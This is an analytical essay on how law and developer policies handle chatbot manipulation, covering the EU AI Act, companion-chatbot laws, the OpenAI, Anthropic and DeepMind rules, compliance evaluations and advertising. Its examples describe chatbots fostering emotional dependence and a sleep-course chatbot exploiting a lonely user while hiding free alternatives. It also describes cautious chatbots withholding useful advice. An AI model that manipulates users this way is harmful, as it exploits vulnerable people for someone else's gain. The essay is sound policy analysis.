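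### Could many small influences break the ban?

The limits could in principle be written into law and developers' rules. The Commission tells regulators to consider cumulative effects when judging how severe a harm is. It notes that psychological harm can build up unnoticed, and that even short-lived effects may be significant if they occur often. Its examples include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, possibly leading to suicide.

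Slow financial harm would be harder to fit into the legal definition of significant harm. The number of people affected is relevant, but the effect on each person must still be significant. If a chatbot talked 100,000 people into wasting €40 each, they would lose €4 million in total, but perhaps none of the individual losses would count as significant harm.

Regulators also need a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. Over several months, a user may change jobs or lose a parent, and a company is not responsible for outside events it could not foresee. Trials can show that a design causes harm on average without showing whom it harmed. Kirk and colleagues, for example, could estimate how many more people showed a pattern that may indicate dependence with a warmer chatbot, but not which of them would have avoided it with a colder one. Because of the words "reasonably likely",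 a regulator could rely on such a trial without finding an individual victim. The regulator would still have to argue that the pattern amounts to significant harm, and might need data that only the company holds.

The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the highest fines in the Act. The bans could realistically apply to a companion app that drives people towards self-harm, but not to a chatbot that barely shifts political opinions over eight weeks, even if its operator secretly told it to influence them.

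Other EU laws have a lower threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. A practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. The EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can be misleading because of how it is presented. But the directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it does not apply to a chatbot that pushes a political opinion and sells nothing.

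### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a conversation about personal matters. At the start of an interaction, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, though this is required no more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

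California's law followed in January 2026. It requires a similar procedure for suicidal users, and a notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. Users injured by a violation can sue.

These laws address relationships that last for months, but they base their reminders on the length of a single session. Someone who talks to a companion for half an hour every night never reaches the three-hour mark. An adult in California who knows that her companion is an AI may never see a reminder. The experiments on disclosure also give little reason to expect that repeating a fact users already know will have much effect. A break after three hours could help a teenager get to bed, but it would do little to stop a preference for AI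 over friends from growing over several weeks.

China's internet regulator proposed going further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also told providers to assess how dependent users had become and to step in when they showed signs of addiction, and it barred providers from designing services to replace human contact. These rules address long use more directly, but a provider can only assess dependence by watching what people confide over time, so the draft would have required the kind of monitoring that raises privacy concerns for the relational view.

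### What developers forbid their own models

OpenAI (2025) sets out its rules in a public document, the Model Spec. Some are "root" rules, which neither operators nor users can override, and others are defaults, which they can change. This account uses the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention new guidance on teenagers but no change to the rules discussed here.

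The Model Spec forbids a model from ever steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. A root rule also forbids the model from trying to earn revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough.

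Operators have much more freedom. In another example, a shop tells its chatbot not to bring up other stores, and to steer customers who ask about them back to its own products. OpenAI wants the model to comply. By default, the model must not withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding, but an operator can explicitly instruct it to. The model also keeps the operator's instructions private by default. So the same sales pitch may be forbidden when it benefits OpenAI and allowed when it benefits an operator, although the user has the same interest in knowing about it in both cases.

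The Model Spec treats tailored political persuasion more strictly. A root rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, even if the user says he is the target. In one example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate. The model should give him general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

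The approved answer also offers this father information on AI policy and on matters that might interest a parent. Choosing topics to suit him is still tailoring, which shows how little separates tailored information from tailored persuasion. The rule also focuses on tailoring, the part of political persuasion that added least in the large British experiments. A chatbot that gave every voter the same claims would not break the rule, though OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit political campaigning and political messaging at scale.

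Another root rule forbids the model from forming a relationship with a user that undermines her capacity or desire for human ones. If she says she feels like giving up on her friends, it should suggest telling them how she feels, and must not present itself as the one who understands her. Teenagers have extra protections. According to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft and commented that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance their use with human contact.

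Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is closer to the view that influence must work through a person's own reasoning. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing its influence, or if the person would be upset to discover it. Anthropic accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection, such as relying on Claude for code without wanting to learn programming. Operators can restrict what Claude does, but cannot direct it to manipulate users against their own interests.

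In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if, over the course of its interactions with people, it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so add to harm on a severe scale. This could include influence that builds up over time, but a chatbot could manipulate people into buying sleep courses for years without coming close to the threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from the catastrophic risks it tracks in April 2025, leaving its Model Spec and usage policies to cover it.

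| | Persuasion | Tailoring | Dependence over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No agenda of the model's own; operators may promote their products | Banned for political manipulation | Root rule on protecting human relationships |
| Anthropic's constitution | Only by legitimate means, whatever the operator wants | Judged like any other influence | Acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection |
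| Google DeepMind's threshold | Only at severe scale | No separate limit | Covers repeated interactions, but only at severe scale |

### How developers check compliance

A written rule does not guarantee that a model follows it. OpenAI tests its models with 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Each prompt is a short conversation with a note on what would count as compliance. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7.

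GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts do not reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. The prompts also describe simple, everyday situations and are not designed to trick the model. With fewer than three prompts per point on average, the test measures only roughly how well a model follows any one rule.

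These tests are poorly suited to checking the rule on human relationships. A short conversation can show whether the model tells a lonely user to drop her friends, but not whether she sees less of them after three months of friendly, individually harmless replies. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations among their next steps, but even a long simulated conversation would not show what happened to a real user's friendships. To find that out, OpenAI would need trials that follow real users for months.

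Long use also makes each person more likely to encounter a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 1% of conversations, at random. Someone who has one conversation a day for 90 days then has about a 60% chance (1 − 0.99⁹⁰) of encountering at least one breach.

Anthropic's use of a classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations, described earlier, is better in this respect because it covers the responses users receive. But a classifier applied to one conversation at a time can still miss a pattern spread over thirty. Both companies also evaluate their own models. An outside auditor could repeat OpenAI's test, since the company has released the prompts, but would need its cooperation to follow users over time.

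### Advertising next to the answer

ChatGPT now carries advertising. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence what the model says. Ads appear below the response with the advertiser's name and logo, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users on the Plus, Pro and business plans do not see ads, nor do users OpenAI identifies as under 18. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

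This arrangement keeps the sales talk out of the chatbot's own answers, unlike the set-up in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Outsiders could also test the promise by putting the same questions to accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the answers. An indirect effect would be harder to detect. A company that earns money from advertisements has a reason to keep people chatting, and could train its model to do so without any advertiser influencing any particular answer.

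Advertisements can be tailored to the user even when they are kept apart from the answer. OpenAI selects advertisements by their expected relevance and outcomes, using signals such as the context and intent of the current conversation. If a user has ad personalisation turned on, OpenAI may also draw on past chats and memory. If she turns it off, OpenAI will still match advertisements to her current conversation. Personalised advertisements were not available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland when OpenAI introduced them.

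So the company may use something a user confided last month to choose which advertisements she sees tonight. The advertiser writes one advertisement for everyone, and the system decides who sees it and when. On the second view, the timing can be as objectionable as the wording. OpenAI said in January 2026 that advertisements would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. That would prevent the most obvious abuses if its software recognises those subjects reliably, but it might not recognise a complaint about being too tired to concentrate at work as a health question.

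Other companies have made different choices. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, except in some regions, including the EU. Meta says it excludes sensitive subjects such as health and religion. An advertisement that appears in another app days later can't interrupt the conversation, but the user is less likely to connect it with what she told the chatbot.

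### Would these rules have stopped the sleep-course sale?

The AI Act probably would not have stopped this sale. A regulator could argue that the chatbot used a manipulative technique and impaired the woman's decision, because it appealed to her loneliness and her worry about work after a bad night, and did not mention the free guides. But the course helps some people, and the price of one course is unlikely to be significant harm. That could change if the chatbot sold her one product after another until she was in debt, or if many users put off treatment for a serious illness because they were relying on the course. Article 5(1)(b) is even less likely to apply, since neither loneliness nor an ordinary spell of bad sleep is a disability or a specific social situation.

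EU consumer law is more promising because the operator did not make its commercial purpose clear when it mattered, and the chatbot left out facts that could well have changed her decision to buy. The companion laws would add little even if they covered a sleep chatbot, because she already knew she was talking to a machine.

If the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, the sale would have broken the Model Spec. The default rule against misleading omissions applied because the operator had not told the chatbot to hide the alternatives or the seller's identity. Another default encourages the model to recommend professional help with medical problems when appropriate. But the operator could have avoided the rule on omissions by adding an instruction like "Do not mention other products or who owns this service." OpenAI might then have acted against the operator under its usage policies, but only if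 it found out.

Anthropic's constitution would make that sentence less useful to the operator, because Claude is supposed to avoid misleading users through selective emphasis and refuse to exploit their emotions for someone else's benefit. Claude could still recommend the course honestly. Only tests under the same conditions could show whether it would behave this way at two in the morning, after three weeks of friendly conversation.

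### Broad bans or narrow rules

In the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, the ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. Lawmakers later broadened the ban and clarified parts of it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Critics still complain that the ban is unclear and protects people too little.

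People who want a broader ban object mainly to the requirement of significant harm. It leaves most manipulation legal, including manipulation that costs many people a little money or slowly changes their opinions. It also means regulators must prove effects that mostly show up in the company's own records. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs a person even when it turns out well would not require harm at all.

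Their opponents worry that a cautious company would make its chatbot withhold useful advice. "Exploiting a psychological vulnerability" could describe a chatbot that frightens a lonely customer into buying something, but also one that notices she is lonely and suggests a choir. If a mistake could cost 7% of turnover, a company may prefer its chatbot not to make that suggestion. The harm from withheld advice is hard to see because people don't complain about suggestions they never received. The man who plans to stop taking insulin needs a chatbot that will argue with him, and he may need it to mention how frightened his daughter would be.

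Both sides have a point, but about different situations. Consumer law already prohibits misleading sales practices even when they cause no significant harm, and this hasn't stopped pharmacists from giving advice. Such rules are workable because they apply to purchases and depend on facts a regulator can check, such as whether the seller identified itself and mentioned the free alternative. Lawmakers could add specific bans for chatbots, for example on using remembered health details to sell things, without making it legally risky for a chatbot to suggest that a user join a choir.

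Where the operator has nothing to sell, a harm threshold makes more sense, because it is much harder to tell concern from pressure by reading a transcript. But the threshold needs better evidence. A regulator could require the largest chatbot companies to run trials lasting several months and publish the effects on users' spending, beliefs and friendships. Companies would then find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the harm, although they still would not know which sentences to avoid.
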